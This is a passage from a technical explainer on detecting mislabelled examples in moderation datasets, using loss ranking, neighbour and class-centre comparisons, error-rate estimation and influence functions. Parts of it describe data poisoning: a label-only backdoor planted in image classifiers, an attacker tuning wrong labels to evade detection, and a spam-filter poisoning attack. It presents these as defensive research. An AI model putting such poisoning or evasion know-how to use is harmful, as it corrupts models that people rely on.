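The best-known test on text is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned language models for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, then used loss to rank reviews the models had not trained on. Crowd workers checked the most suspicious labels and rejected 69% of those picked by three models together, compared with 41% of those picked by confident learning with an older, simpler classifier. A label counted as wrong unless at least three of five workers confirmed it, so these figures include reviews that people disagreed about. Adding confident learning to the language models changed their results very little on most datasets.

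They also tested more realistic mistakes by restoring labels from workers who had disagreed with the final answer, instead of changing labels at random. One version restored every dissenting label from a single worker, which resembles the effect of one unreliable moderator on a queue. Random errors had much higher losses than correct labels, but the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. People's mistakes depend on the text, so a model can learn to reproduce them.

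The hardest test used tweets in which experts and crowd workers had marked each word's part of speech. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' on 20% of the words. A model trained on the crowd's labels scored 89.3% against those labels, but only 82.0% against the experts'. Chong and colleagues then corrected the most suspicious fifth of the labels used for choosing and testing models. The measured accuracy was still 88.5%, so most of the overstatement remained.

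More recent results on text show that how well loss identifies wrong labels depends heavily on when it is measured. Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B on news articles with human labelling errors, and trained the first two on three other language tasks with random label errors. At the end of training, loss detected wrong labels with an average AUC of 0.56 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DeBERTa on the news articles, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. These were in-sample losses after 20 passes, or six for Qwen, so they don't contradict the earlier out-of-sample results.

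### When the classifier has learned the error

In the running example, a slice of 1,000 slang posts contains 800 violations, and one labeller marks every violation they see there as "harmless". If the labeller handles 20% of the slice, 160 violations are labelled "harmless", along with the 200 posts that really are harmless. The classifier recognises only the slang term and gives every post in the slice a score of 0.64. All 360 "harmless" labels therefore have the same loss, −ln(0.36) = 1.02, so ranking by loss cannot separate the 160 wrong labels from the 200 correct ones.

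| Labeller's share of the slice | Score of the slice | Loss of wrong "harmless" labels | Loss of correct "harmless" labels | Loss of correct "violating" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none left |

At 20%, a reviewer who checked all the "harmless" labels in the slice would still find that 44% were wrong. That exceeds the 30% error rate at which OpenAI's team relabelled everything it had flagged, but the rate could easily fall below 30% if the audit combined the slice with flags from the rest of the data.

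Once the labeller handles more than 37.5% of the slice, the wrong labels have lower loss than the correctly labelled violations. At 50%, the highest losses in the slice belong to the 400 violations that other people labelled correctly, so a reviewer working down the list would check those first. If the labeller handles the whole slice, the 800 wrong labels have almost no loss.

Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because a random split puts the same labeller's errors in every fold. Each model scores one fifth of the slang posts after training on the other four fifths, which have the same proportion of wrong labels, so the score is still 0.64 in the first case and zero in the last. Splitting the data by labeller would help more, because a model trained only on other people's labels would score the slice at 0.80, so this labeller's unbroken run of "harmless" labels would stand out. But if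 nobody else labels posts in the slice, the model has to rely on similar posts without the slang term.

Loss ranking catches errors when correct labels on similar posts clearly outnumber them and few correct labels go against the majority. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 slang posts were violations and the labeller marked only 50 of those violations harmless. The model would score each post in the slice 0.94, and the 60 "harmless" labels would each have a loss of 2.81. Five out of six of those labels would be wrong, so they would be well worth reviewing. The method is therefore much better at finding slips, misread posts and a careless labeller's errors in a shared queue than errors a specialist makes consistently.

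Real classifiers can do better than this example because they use more of a post than one term. Early in training, before the classifier has learned what is special about the slang, a blatant threat labeled "harmless" still resembles other threats and should have a high loss. Averaging the loss over training preserves some of that evidence. But this has limits when wrong labels dominate. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, one class of clothing had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better on it than picking examples at random.

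The largest test of errors that a model has learned uses scanned documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a dataset that researchers use to test document classifiers, made up of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Seven students spent about two years checking every label against written criteria. About 10.5% were wrong, and many of the errors followed a pattern. Of the supposed letters that the team relabeled, 84% were memos.

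They then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven different models. The students' review had found 11.8% of those labels wrong or doubtful, but the models' estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. The pages flagged with each model included only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. The text models BERT and RoBERTa each found about 22%. The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels, probably because it had learned the faulty conventions best.

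One recurring page in the collection contains only a notice that an image is not available online. Most copies are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set, including 11 with other labels. Flagging labels that disagree with the predictions would catch those 11 but miss the other 43, although none of the 54 belongs to any category. About a third of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training set. When duplicates share a wrong label, an out-of-sample prediction isn't really independent, and the same would apply to reposts on a social network.

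Controlled experiments show that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to a similar class, confident learning's AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.97 when 60% of the labels were wrong at random. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced errors by degrading images and table entries until a group of models misclassified them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two well-known training methods that treat low-loss examples as correctly labeled, then failed in ways that did not occur with similar numbers of errors from unreliable raters. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) had found that even small numbers of errors do more damage when they depend on the content, and that methods meant to limit the damage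 generally failed in the same cases.

OpenAI's team also used a check better suited to learned errors. For training posts with high scores, they removed words one at a time until the score fell below 0.8, to find the words the prediction depended on. This showed that the model treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training posts containing it were violations. The labels on those posts may all have been correct. The check only identifies a suspicious rule, so someone still has to read the posts to see whether wrong labels produced it.

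### Rare posts with correct labels

High-loss labels need human review before anyone deletes them because some are correct, like those on the 200 harmless slang posts. These posts might be jokes, quotations or uses of a reclaimed slur, but most posts that look like them are violations. If a program deleted all 360 "harmless" labels in the slice, it would remove the 200 correct labels along with the 160 errors. The slice's score would rise from 0.64 to 1, so the classifier would flag every future use of the term.

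Ranking by loss can also make correct labels look suspicious throughout a rare class, and violations are usually rare. Classifiers tend to be underconfident about rare classes, so even correct labels there have high losses. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a two-class dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the points. Each class contains five wrong labels, yet the ten most suspicious points all come from the smaller class.

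Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 belong to the class. This takes a separate set of labelled examples but little computation. They tested it on 19 text and tabular datasets from a benchmark by George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. The benchmark's labels come from crude rules, such as treating any film review that contains "pleasant" as positive, so the errors depend on the text. Filtering with calibrated scores led to significantly better classifiers. The main tests calibrated on correct labels, which a platform would have to produce by careful review.

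A simpler precaution is to rank posts separately within each class, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) recommends, because losses in different classes are not comparable. Neither measure protects rare kinds of posts within a class. A harmless post in an unusual dialect is still ranked against millions of ordinary harmless posts.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) proposes finding wrong labels by training a separate classifier, with its own thresholds, for each group of people or posts. In a simulation, 30% of the examples belonged to a minority group, and 40% of that group's positive labels had been flipped to negative. In the majority group, most errors were negative labels flipped to positive. Separate classifiers found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident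 learning and flagged fewer correct ones, with the largest gains in the minority group. The method also did better on hate speech data.

However, someone has to define the groups in advance, and enough of the labels in each group must be correct. If one labeller handled the whole slang slice and marked all 1,000 examples "harmless", a separate classifier trained on that slice would flag none of them.

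## Comparing each label with those of similar posts

Ranking by loss relies on a classifier trained on the same labels it is used to check. A program can instead compare each post's label with the labels of similar posts. If a comment marked "violating" closely resembles twenty comments marked "harmless", its label is worth rechecking.

### Neighbours and class centres

Comparing a post's label with those of similar posts requires a measure of similarity. A language model can convert each post into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and posts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A post's nearest neighbours are the posts most similar to it, and a class centre is the average direction of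 the arrows for all posts with the same label.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, use both ideas to score labels. The neighbour-disagreement score is

*d* = (number of the *k* nearest neighbours with a different label) / *k*,

and the centre score is

*g* = (similarity to the most similar class centre) − (similarity to the centre of the post's own label).

The centre score is zero when a post is closest to its own class's centre, and positive when another class fits it better.

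Here is an invented example with eight posts and embeddings of only two numbers, so that an angle describes each post completely.

| Posts | Angles | Label | *d*, with *k* = 3 | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threats | 70°, 80°, 90°, 100° | violating (right) | 0 | 0 |
| Three jokes | 0°, 10°, 20° | harmless (right) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Joke between siblings | 15° | violating (wrong) | 1 | 0.46 |

The sibling joke's three nearest neighbours are the other jokes, all labelled "harmless", so *d* is 1. The harmless centre lies at 10°, 5° from the sibling joke, which gives a similarity of 0.996. The violating centre lies at about 73°, which gives a similarity of 0.536. The difference between the two similarities is 0.46.

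Without the mislabelled joke, the violating centre would be at 85°. Wrong labels therefore shift the centres that the method uses to detect them. Dey and Islam reduce this problem by dropping the 20% of posts in each class that lie furthest from its centre and recomputing the centre. In the example, this removes the sibling joke from the violating class and raises the joke's score to 0.65.

Comparing posts with the centre of each class works best when each class is a compact group. "Harmless" posts include recipes, football results and jokes, and their average may not resemble any of them. Comparing each post with its nearest neighbours avoids this problem, but violations are rare, so even a correctly labelled threat may have mostly harmless neighbours if the embedding is imprecise.

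Some similar-looking scores don't compare a post's label with its neighbours' labels. One method in *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a comparison of ways to find wrong labels in text, scores a post by how mixed its neighbours' labels are. The sibling joke would get the lowest possible score because its neighbours all have the same label.

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) show in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* that using more neighbours makes their majority vote more reliable, but also makes it more likely that some of them really belong to another class. Suppose up to 40% of labels are wrong, and 20% of posts have a different true label from at least one of their five nearest neighbours. They estimate that going from 5 neighbours to 20 is then not worthwhile if more than 47% of posts have a different true label from at least one of their 20 nearest neighbours.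 They used ten neighbours in their main experiments.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

Neighbours can also help estimate how many labels are wrong. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat the labels of a post and its two nearest neighbours as three labels for the same post. They assume that the three posts have the same true label, and that labelling errors are independent and occur at rates that don't depend on a post's content.

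Let *p* be the share of posts that break the policy, *u* the chance that a violation gets the label "violating", and *v* the chance that a harmless post does. Let *m*₁ be the share of posts labelled "violating", *m*₂ the share of neighbouring pairs in which both posts have that label, and *m*₃ the share of triples in which all three do. Then

*m*₁ = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*

*m*₂ = *pu*² + (1 − *p*)*v*²

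*m*₃ = *pu*³ + (1 − *p*)*v*³.

The platform can count the three shares on the left, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. With two classes, the solution follows from

*u* + *v* = (*m*₃ − *m*₁*m*₂) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) and *uv* = (*u* + *v*)*m*₁ − *m*₂.

Suppose the counts are 24%, 13.6% and 10.32%. Then *u* + *v* is 0.9 and *uv* is 0.08, so *u* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.1, assuming that labellers do better than chance, and *p* is 0.2. Labellers miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts, so a third of the "violating" labels and about 5% of the "harmless" ones are wrong. The method then flags that share of the labels in each class, starting with those that have the least support among their neighbours.

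Both assumptions can fail in moderation. If neighbouring posts have different true labels, the method counts some correct labels as errors. If one labeller marks every post in a slice "harmless", the method counts the neighbours' agreement as evidence that the labels are right.

Zhu and colleagues applied this method to 11 datasets for training safe language models, seven of them drawn from Civil Comments. They made the embeddings with a general-purpose sentence model. The method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels, ranging from 2.22% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.11% for a set of conversations about harmful requests. It flagged 4.82% of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments.

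People did not check most of the flags, so these figures are not confirmed error rates. The highest figure is also weak evidence about the labellers' accuracy, because the original labels in that dataset recorded which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues labelled the less harmful one "harmless" even if both were harmful.

The estimated error rates for toxicity are also implausible, because they imply that nearly 30% of harmless comments are labeled "toxic", when only 14% of all comments are.

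Zhu and colleagues did have people recheck 2,000 comments for toxicity, half of them flagged and half not:

| Comments | Rechecked | Reviewers rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 415 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 189 |

They report that the method found 415 of 604 errors, or 69%. That figure applies only to this sample, half of which was flagged, compared with less than 5% of the whole collection. If flagged and unflagged comments are weighted by their actual shares of the collection, about 2% of all comments would be flagged and wrong, and 18% would be wrong but not flagged. The method would therefore find only about a tenth of the labels that reviewers would reject. Some of those labels may reflect a difference in standards, since the dataset counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original raters did.

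Flagged labels were still more than twice as likely to be wrong as the others, so the flags are useful for deciding what to review. Changing the labels automatically is much riskier. Reviewers agreed with only 342 of the 903 changes the method would have made from "non-toxic" to "toxic". Even so, a BERT classifier trained on the automatically changed labels did better on the rechecked comments than one trained on the original labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54%, compared with 47%.

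### Which features to compare

Dey and Islam tested whether a neighbour check fails because of the score or because of the embeddings. They kept the images, labels and scores the same and changed only the embeddings.

The data were 50,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs. An attacker had planted a label-only backdoor in them by changing 3% of the labels and none of the images. In one version, a network trained on these data classified 99.7% of truck photographs as deer when they carried a faint added pattern. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

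The harder case made dogs with the pattern look like cats to the network. Dey and Islam measured detection by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the loss tests, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They also reported a form of average precision, which is high when wrong labels are clustered near the top of the list. A random ranking would score about 0.03 on it here.

| Source of the features | Neighbour test, AUROC | Neighbour test, average precision | Trimmed centres, average precision |
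|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 is a public image model that learned from unlabelled pictures, so its features don't depend on the labels. The last row is a control rather than a practical defence, because someone with correct labels would not need to look for wrong ones. Its network has the same design as the one in the first row, so the poor result in the first row must come from training on the corrupted labels.

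This happens because training fits the network's features to the wrong labels. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat", the network lowers its loss by changing the image's features until the final layer predicts "cat". By the end of training, the image's features are close to those of cat images, which have the same label, so the neighbour test does not flag it.

Li and colleagues saw the same change with ordinary human errors. About 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs in their loss test had wrong labels. After two passes through the training data, 45% of the photographs had a different label from most of their ten nearest neighbours, but after 40 passes only 9% did. In their tests on text, a neighbour vote using the finished model's features had an average AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance.

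The trained network's loss revealed more about the errors than its features did. On the dog and cat data, ranking the labels by loss gave an AUROC of 0.757. But to find 90% of the wrong labels, a reviewer going down that list would also have to check 29,393 correct ones, compared with 2,082 for trimmed centres on DINOv2 features. Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the network once.

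Label-independent features don't improve every defence. One older method looks for two clusters within each class, which a backdoored network may create, rather than comparing labels. Its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the corrupted network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's, where the backdoor had created no clusters.

### A better detection score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also deleted the most suspicious examples and retrained the network. Without any deletion, the dog and cat attack succeeded on 94.7% of dogs with the pattern. A network trained on correct labels mistook 6.1% of them for cats anyway. The table shows what happened when each test chose the same number of examples to delete, 2,728, using DINOv2 features:

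| Test | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neighbours with each label | 0.971 | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Class centres | 0.951 | 0.67 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class centres | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

The two tests with the lowest AUROC produced the safest networks. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but deletion affects only about the top 5%. Average precision is a better guide because it gives more weight to the top of the list.

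It is still imperfect, since trimming improved average precision without making the retrained network safer. The difference in safety could be chance, because attack success varied by about 2.5 points between repeated training runs with trimmed centres. The gap between confident learning and class centres is far too large to be chance.

The encouraging results come from a single image dataset, CIFAR-10, one network design and one attack that worked as expected. DINOv2 also suits this dataset unusually well. When the labels are correct, a simple neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. Dey and Islam did not run tests on unfamiliar material, such as medical scans.

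An attacker who knows the defence can do much better. When Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's features and scoring program, the centre test found only 1.4% of the wrong labels designed to evade it, while the neighbour test, which had looked weaker, found 58.5%. Against such attackers, deleting suspicious examples reduced attack success by only 4 to 5 percentage points, whichever test the defender used.

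The defence still forced these attackers to weaken their attacks to avoid detection. After deletion, the attacks succeeded only 14% to 24% of the time, compared with 94.7% originally, so avoiding detection must already have caused most of the drop.

Comparing neighbours also works less well for some classes than for others. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs that would still match at least half of their neighbours if someone relabelled them "cat". They found no such trucks when the new label was "deer", and on that pair deletion removed the backdoor completely. On the other three pairs they tested, about a quarter of the attack survived. Four pairs, only one with a count of zero, are too few to establish a rule, but counting this way does identify examples whose wrong labels a neighbour test would miss.

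### Similar words, different labels

Moderation data is likely to have many such examples, because posts with nearly the same words can deserve different labels. "You're dead when I get home" is a joke between siblings but may be a threat from a stranger. If the embedding covers only the text, it is identical for both comments. A neighbour test may then flag whichever label is less common, even though both are correct.

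A single word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its embedding much. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple test that requires a sentence to be closer to a paraphrase than to its negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also reports that some models place a negated sentence closer to the original than a copy with only superficial changes. "I will hurt you" and "I won't hurt you" could therefore be close neighbours.

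Label-independent features are useful only if they reflect the distinction that the policy makes. Zhu, Dong and Liu found this with CIFAR-10 photographs that had human labelling errors. Their method had an F1 score of 87% with features from CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, but only 60% with features from a network trained on the correct labels of a different photograph collection. The latter features were independent of the labels under review, but they suited a different task.

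The closest text experiment even seems to contradict Dey and Islam. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, corrupted the labels of film reviews and of short web search results. They compared features from BERT, fine-tuned on the corrupted labels, with features from general Llama models that had never seen those labels. The table gives their detection accuracy among the top-ranked examples when 10% of labels were wrong:

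| Data and type of error | Fine-tuned BERT | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random errors | 73.2% | 29.5% |
| Film reviews, errors on similar texts | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| Search results, random errors | 89.2% | 61.9% |
| Search results, errors on similar texts | 64.0% | 63.1% |

The model trained on the wrong labels did better in every row, but it had two advantages that Dey and Islam's network lacked. Dang and colleagues kept the version of BERT that performed best on separate validation data, and that version may have been saved before BERT memorised many errors. They also took the neighbours from the validation data, whose labels they had not corrupted.

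Nobody had trained the Llama features to separate good reviews from bad, so two reviews of the same film could be neighbours even if one praised it and the other did not. Moderation can have the same problem, because a general embedding may group posts by topic when the policy depends on tone or intent. Fine-tuning can emphasise the right distinction, but if it uses the labels under review, the model can also learn their errors.

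Errors concentrated on similar texts were much harder for BERT to find than random ones. With 5% of the search results mislabelled, its accuracy fell from 85.3% for random errors to 47.6% for concentrated ones.

### When all the neighbours are wrong

A majority vote among neighbours works well when errors are scattered. If 11 neighbours have the same true label, and each has an independent 20% chance of being labelled wrongly, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with a labeller who marks every poodle as a cat. A poodle's neighbours are mostly other poodles, which are also labelled as cats, so the vote repeats the mistake.

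In their experiment with handwritten digits, a network trained with 20% of the labels wrong at random still classified almost every test image correctly. When the same share of errors were concentrated in groups of similar images, accuracy dropped to about 80%, because the network learned the wrong labels wherever they formed the majority.

The running example has the same problem when one labeller marks the whole slang slice "harmless". If a post's 20 nearest neighbours all use the slang term, they all have the same wrong label as the post, so its disagreement score is zero. Label-independent features don't prevent this, because the comparison itself uses the wrong labels.

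The test can still work if the embedding depends more on the threat than on the slang. If 12 of a threatening post's 20 neighbours are threats without the slang, all correctly labelled "violating", the score is 0.6 and a majority rule flags the post. With only eight such neighbours, the score is 0.4 and the rule misses the error. A specialised embedding that recognises the slang very well could therefore work worse here than one that places the posts near threats in ordinary language.

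If the labeller handles only half of the slice, chosen at random, 40% of the slice's posts have the label "violating". When all of a post's neighbours come from the slice, wrong "harmless" labels score 0.4 on average and correct "violating" labels score 0.6. The test then ranks the correct labels as more suspicious, just as loss does.

One simple improvement is to compare each post only with neighbours that other people labelled. In the half of the slice that the others handled, 80% of posts are labelled "violating", so this labeller's 500 "harmless" labels would have an average score of 0.8. A reviewer would still have to separate the 100 correct labels from the 400 wrong ones.

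Comparing a label with those of similar posts helps only if the other labellers apply the policy correctly. Larson and Leach found that people made the same kinds of mistakes throughout their collection of scanned documents, which they attribute to categories whose boundaries nobody had specified.

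## Tracing the model's mistakes to training examples

When one labeller has marked a whole slice of the data "harmless", neither loss nor a comparison with similar posts exposes the errors. Another approach is to start from a post the classifier gets wrong and look for the training examples that led to the mistake. The influence of a training example is how much the classifier's behaviour would change without it.

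### Training with and without an example

For a training post *z* and a test post *t*, the exact definition is

influence of *z* on *t* = (loss on *t* after training without *z*) − (loss on *t* after training with *z*).

A positive value means that *z* helps the classifier judge *t*, because the loss would be higher without it. A negative value means that *z* makes the prediction worse. The direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model once with *z* and once without it.

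An early use of tracing mistakes to training examples was in spam filtering. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word occurs in spam. They simulated an attacker who sent spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learned to associate those words with spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. The messages were correctly labelled as spam, but the same method can be applied to wrong labels.

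The "reject on negative impact" defence tested each new message before the filter learned from it. It drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail, trained the filter with and without the new message, and compared the mistakes on the validation messages. It repeated this five times and averaged the results. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while each of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values therefore excluded every attack message from training and kept all the ordinary spam.

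The defence failed against a narrower attack that aimed to block one particular future email. The attack affected only words likely to appear in that email, so the damage might not show up in the mail that the filter already had. Errors in a slice cause the same problem. If no validation post contains the slang term, removing the incorrect labels doesn't change the test result.

Retraining also becomes impractical as the data grows, because the effect of adding one message is visible in a set of 20 but almost disappears in a set of a million. Training a neural network is also partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. An engineer would have to repeat each run and average the results (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*).

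Removing one example at a time can also miss errors that many labels share. Suppose the labeller in the running example handles half of the slang slice and marks 400 violations "harmless", which lowers the slice's score to 0.40. Removing one of those labels raises the score only to 0.4004, but removing all 400 raises it to 0.67, and the classifier flags the slice again. Brophy and colleagues ran tests on 22 datasets with models that combine many small decision trees. Retraining with one example removed at a time identified the single most influential example but was poor at finding the most influential set.

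### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, an older statistical method, can use a single trained model to estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning. It relies on gradients and on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss.

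The gradient of the loss on a post is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each number in the list is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Here *g_z* is the gradient for the training post and *g_t* is the gradient for the test post.

The Hessian, *H*, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values. When the curve is steep, removing one post hardly moves the parameters because the other training posts hold them in place, but when it is shallow, removing one post can move them a lot. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.

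The formula follows in three steps. Training minimises the average loss over *n* posts, and at the minimum the gradient of that average is zero. If *z* now gets a small extra weight ε, the parameters shift by an amount Δ to a new minimum, where

*H*Δ + ε*g_z* ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹*g_z*.

Each post has weight 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* amounts to setting ε = −1/*n*. The parameters then move by *H*⁻¹*g_z*/*n*. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the test post, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the change in its loss:

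influence of *z* on *t* ≈ (1/*n*) *g_t* · *H*⁻¹*g_z*.

To check this on the running example, suppose the labeller handles 20% of the slice, so that posts in the slice score 0.64, and the crude classifier has one parameter that affects only posts with the slang term. In logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, the gradient for this parameter is the score minus the label, where "violating" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0. The gradient is 0.64 for a wrong "harmless" label and −0.36 for a violating test post. Each of the 1,000 posts adds 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304 to the curvature, for a total of 230.4. The factors of *n* cancel, so the estimated influence is 0.64 × (−0.36)/230.4 = −0.001.

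Retraining without that label would leave 640 "violating" labels among 999 and lower the loss on the test post from 0.4463 to 0.4453, the same change as estimated. Koh and Liang also found that estimated and actual changes matched closely when they removed training images one at a time and retrained a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits.

### Adding up the steps of training

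*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the model through training. A training step on the post *z* moves the parameters by −η*g_z*, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on *t* by η*g_z* · *g_t*.

In the ideal version, each step uses one post, and a post's influence is the total amount by which its own steps lowered the loss on *t*. The influences of all the training posts then add up to the whole fall in that loss. Real training uses batches of posts, so engineers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and assume that training used each post once between them. The working formula is

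TracIn(*z*, *t*) = Σ*ₖ* η*ₖ* *g_z*(*k*) · *g_t*(*k*), summed over the checkpoints *k*.

In logistic regression, the full gradient is (*s* − *y*)*x*, where *s* is the score, *y* is the label and *x* is the list of numbers describing the post. This example uses a single checkpoint with a learning rate of 1, where the classifier scores every post at 0.3. The test post is a violation (*y* = 1), so its *s* − *y* is −0.7. The first two training posts have the same *x* as the test post, with Euclidean length 1.

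| Training post | *s* − *y* | Overlap of features with the test post | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation wrongly labelled "harmless" | 0.3 | 1 | −0.21 |
| Violation correctly labelled "violating" | −0.7 | 1 | +0.49 |
| Post with unrelated features | any | 0 | 0 |

The wrong label lowers the test post's score, so its influence is negative. But a harmless post with the same features and a correct label would also get −0.21, because the product measures which way a label pushes the classifier, whether or not the label is right.

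*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, calls the assumptions behind the ideal version unrealistic, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few unusual examples have very large gradients, which inflate estimates of their influence.

### Self-influence and loss

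An engineer with no trusted labels can still compute each training post's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. Self-influence is usually high for isolated errors. Other posts provide little support for a wrong label on an otherwise ordinary post, so the model fits that label mainly because it is in the training set.

A post's self-influence also closely resembles its loss. In logistic regression with features of length 1, the TracIn product of a post with itself is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the post's label. Both this product and the loss, −ln(*p*), rise as *p* falls, so they rank posts identically. The version with the Hessian multiplies (1 − *p*)² by *x* · *H*⁻¹*x*, which is larger for posts with unusual features. That factor can bring wrong labels on unusual posts to the top of the list, but it can do the same for correct labels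 on posts in a rare dialect.

Koh and Liang compared self-influence with training loss as ways to find wrong labels in a spam dataset. They flipped 10% of the labels at random among 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression model on the words, and simulated a reviewer who worked down a ranked list and corrected each flipped label. Over 40 repetitions, the reviewer found the flipped labels faster when the list was ranked by self-influence than by training loss, and the model's accuracy on new emails recovered sooner.

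This is limited evidence for moderation, because the errors were random and the model was simple. Loss is also a much stronger alternative to self-influence when measured early in training, as in the photograph tests by Li, Fan and colleagues. A platform that saves early losses would need evidence that adding self-influence improves on them.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to be mislabelled or ambiguous. That is a good yield, but it doesn't show that loss would have found fewer.

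### Influence on chosen validation posts

Influence differs more from loss when an engineer measures influence on separate validation posts with trustworthy labels. The difference is clearest when the labeller handles half of the slang slice and the classifier has learned the error. The table's last column multiplies each label's gradient by the gradient of a trusted violating post from the same slice. The classifier also scores that post at 0.40.

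| Labels in the slice | Number | Loss | Self-influence | Influence on the trusted post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "harmless" | 400 | 0.51 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Correct "harmless" | 200 | 0.51 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Correct "violating" | 400 | 0.92 | 0.36 | +0.36 |

Self-influence, like loss, ranks the correct "violating" labels as most suspicious. Ranking by influence on the trusted post reverses this order and puts all 600 "harmless" labels first, and two thirds of those labels are wrong.

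The result depends on the trusted posts. If none of them resembles the slice, every product is zero. If they come from the slice but repeat the labeller's error of marking violations "harmless", the signs flip and the correct "violating" labels appear to cause the model's mistakes.

When the labeller handles the entire slice, the model's score for those posts falls almost to zero, and the gradients of the wrong labels shrink with it. At a score of 0.01, the gradient product with a trusted violating post is only −0.0099. TracIn can recover some of the evidence from earlier checkpoints, since the product was −0.25 when the score was 0.5. The Hessian formula compensates by dividing by the curvature, which has shrunk just as much. Trusted posts can therefore expose an error even when every training label in the slice supports it.

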